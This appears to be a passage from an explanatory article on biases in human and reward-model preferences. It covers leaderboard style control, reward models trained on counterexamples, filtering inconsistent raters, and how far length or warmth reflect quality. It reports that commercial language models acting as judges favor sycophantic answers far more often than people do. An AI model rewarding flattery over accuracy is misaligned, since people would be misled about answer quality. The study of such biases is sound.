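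Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a similar pattern on another public leaderboard. An answer 2,000 tokens shorter than its rival won 20% of the time, while one 2,000 tokens longer won 67%. Correcting for length moved Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro from first place to fourth.

Arena publishes its text, vision, search and document leaderboards both with and without style control. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, Arena made the ordinary Bradley-Terry ranking the default for search in August 2025 because style affected search votes differently from votes on ordinary chat.

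In May 2026, Arena added a term to the formula for each of two biases unrelated to style. It had begun turning some one-model chats into comparisons partway through, and found that voters in these comparisons favored the answer on the left. They also favored models from the company whose model had written the earlier replies.

Correcting for position is easy to defend, since being on the left cannot make an answer better. Correcting for company is more debatable, because a model might really be better at continuing a conversation that a related model began. In an earlier analysis, LMArena (2025) found that Gemini models did better in later rounds when the preceding answer also came from a Gemini model.

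### Training on counterexamples

A developer can also try to correct a reward model by training it on extra examples. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* tested this with five features: length, structure (such as lists), jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. The researchers first measured how much each feature affected reward models and people. For each feature, they had GPT-4o rewrite an answer to each of 100 questions to strengthen the feature, then rewrite the result to weaken it. They compared the two rewritten versions so that side effects of rewriting would be similar in both.

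Three people judged each pair. For every feature except vagueness, they were workers recruited through Prolific, who had to write detailed justifications for their choices. The researchers judged the vagueness pairs because many of the questions required technical knowledge.

Four reward models often favored features that people disliked. They scored the longer version higher in 60.1% of pairs, while people preferred it in 33.7%. For jargon, the figures were 47.5% and 20.9%. Across all five features, the reward models disagreed with the majority of raters on 39.4% of pairs. The reward models favored the sycophantic version slightly less often than people did, but commercial language models acting as judges chose it about 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people.

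Some of this disagreement may arise because the human raters disagreed with each other. The researchers counted a unanimous vote as 100% agreement and a two-to-one vote as 67%, and agreement averaged 72% for length and 74% for sycophancy. Three people choosing between two answers by tossing coins would average 75%, although the actual raters could also declare a tie, which makes unanimity less likely. When raters are this divided, a reward model that disagrees with the majority is not clearly wrong.

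These raters also had to justify their choices, which makes them a poor stand-in for people who vote casually. The gap between people and reward models could therefore partly reflect a difference between these raters and the people who labeled the training data.

To create counterexamples, the researchers took existing preference labels where neither answer had the feature and had GPT-4o add it to the rejected answer. For jargon, this meant pairing the preferred plain answer with a jargon-filled version of the rejected one. They trained the reward models further on 500 to 1,000 such examples per feature, mixing in 250 ordinary examples for structure and jargon. The table shows the changes in percentage points.

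| Feature | Change in how often reward models favored it | Change in disagreement with people | 95% confidence interval for disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | -29.8 | -22.7 | -36.0 to -9.4 |
| Jargon | -25.8 | -17.0 | -31.1 to -2.9 |
| Length | -15.2 | -3.4 | -17.8 to 11.0 |
| Sycophancy | -7.9 | +3.8 | -11.0 to 18.7 |
| Structure | -10.0 | +4.7 | -5.4 to 14.9 |

The extra training clearly improved agreement with people on vagueness and jargon. It made no clear difference for the other three features, although average disagreement fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. Scores on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, hardly changed.

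The results for sycophancy and structure show a weakness of the method. Every counterexample puts the feature in the losing answer, so the reward model learns to penalize the feature even if it didn't favor it more than people do. For structure, the reward models' preference was close to people's before the training and weaker than people's afterward. A developer therefore needs to know how much people value a feature before training a model against it.

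### Removing inconsistent raters

Correcting for style keeps every label, but some labels may not record a real preference. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, looked for raters who contradicted themselves in two datasets with scores from 0 to 100: PRISM, where people rated AI answers, and PluriHarms, where they rated how harmful users' requests were. They called a pair of scores inconsistent if the same person rated two very similar items at least 15 points apart. This was true of 20% of the pairs in PRISM and 36% of those in PluriHarms.

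One PRISM rater saw the same reply to "Hello" three times and scored it 10, 50 and 100. In PluriHarms, one person rated the harm of two differently worded requests for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor at 100 and 0. Some large gaps in PluriHarms were justified, because the requests in four of the seven pairs differed in how harmful they were. In the other three pairs, where the requests were equivalent, 16.7% of ratings differed by more than 30 points.

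Ghafouri and colleagues then tested how much these raters affected the harm labels. The more inconsistent half of the raters gave harm scores 13.2 points lower on average than the more consistent half, so the inconsistency did not cancel out. Removing highly inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of requests. Background and personality explained little of the difference between raters, so a developer could not easily screen out inconsistent raters in advance.

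The study had no independent measure of harm, so the flipped labels may not be better. The rating scale may also have produced part of the link between consistency and severity. A person who scores nearly every request above 90 has no room for a 15-point gap, while someone who uses the middle of the scale does. Filtering could therefore favor severe raters whether or not they are more accurate. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is still an open question whether filtering improves reward models.

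A rater can be consistent but inaccurate. Suppose one rater always chooses the warmer answer, and the warmer answer is the accurate one in half of all pairs. This rater is right only 50% of the time but would make the same choice every time on a repeated pair. A second rater checks the facts and is right 80% of the time, with errors at random. This rater would give the same verdict on a repeated pair only 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). A filter that removes inconsistent raters would keep the first rater and might remove the second.

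Ghafouri and colleagues also note that one rater may take "helpful" in the instructions to mean informative, while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive. The second rater could choose the warm answer about the well every time and pass any consistency test. Finding such differences requires other methods, such as interviewing raters about how they understand the question.

Since September 2025, Arena has also removed votes from people with statistically anomalous voting patterns. This should help against arbitrary voting, but a preference for long or cheerful answers is not anomalous if most voters share it. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose auditing the finished model for a shared bias instead.

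### When style is part of quality

Ranking models by strength alone removes the whole measured effect of style, even though an answer may be longer because it explains more. LMSYS acknowledges this problem and gives the example of step-by-step reasoning, which could make an answer both longer and better.

Suppose each extra unit of length usually comes with useful detail that adds 0.20 to an answer's log-odds of winning, and raters add another 0.05 for length itself. An analyst who measures only length will estimate g at 0.25. The correction then subtracts 0.25 from the log-odds of a model whose answers are one unit longer, although 0.20 of that came from useful detail.

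LMSYS's figures show that the coefficient for one feature can include the effect of another that was left out of the formula. The coefficient for lists fell from 0.111 to 0.031 when the group added length to the formula. Most of the apparent preference for lists had come from features that go with them, chiefly length. Accuracy or completeness, which the formula doesn't measure, could inflate the coefficient for length in the same way.

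Longer answers usually win on public leaderboards, but in the rewriting experiment, where GPT-4o lengthened answers under instructions to change nothing else, people preferred the longer version only about a third of the time. People may like the information that long answers tend to contain but dislike padding. The comparison is only suggestive, however, because the leaderboard raters and the experiment's raters worked under different conditions. A firmer test would vary length and useful detail separately in the same experiment.

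Correcting for loading time carries a similar risk. On Scale AI's leaderboard, people tended to prefer answers that took longer to load, and correcting for this alone moved the "thinking" version of Claude Opus 4.1 from second place to seventh. Thinking versions of Claude models take longer because they reason before answering, and they beat the ordinary versions on difficult questions, so some of the preference for slow answers may have been a preference for better ones. It is unclear how much the wait itself contributed, since longer waits improved ratings in the experiment by Tan and colleagues but gave no detectable advantage on the French comparison site.

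How much to correct for warmth is partly a value judgment. Even with a perfect estimate of how much warmth affects votes, a developer would still have to decide how much of that effect to remove. A frightened parent may reasonably want a kind answer, and removing the whole effect would give that kindness no weight.

A correction also cannot supply facts that raters lacked. Suppose 69% of raters choose the warm answer about the well over the plain one only because of its tone, and none of them notices the warm answer's error about nitrate. Subtracting the effect of tone brings the two answers to 50% each. The plain answer still gets no credit for being right, because the votes contain no information about which claim is true.
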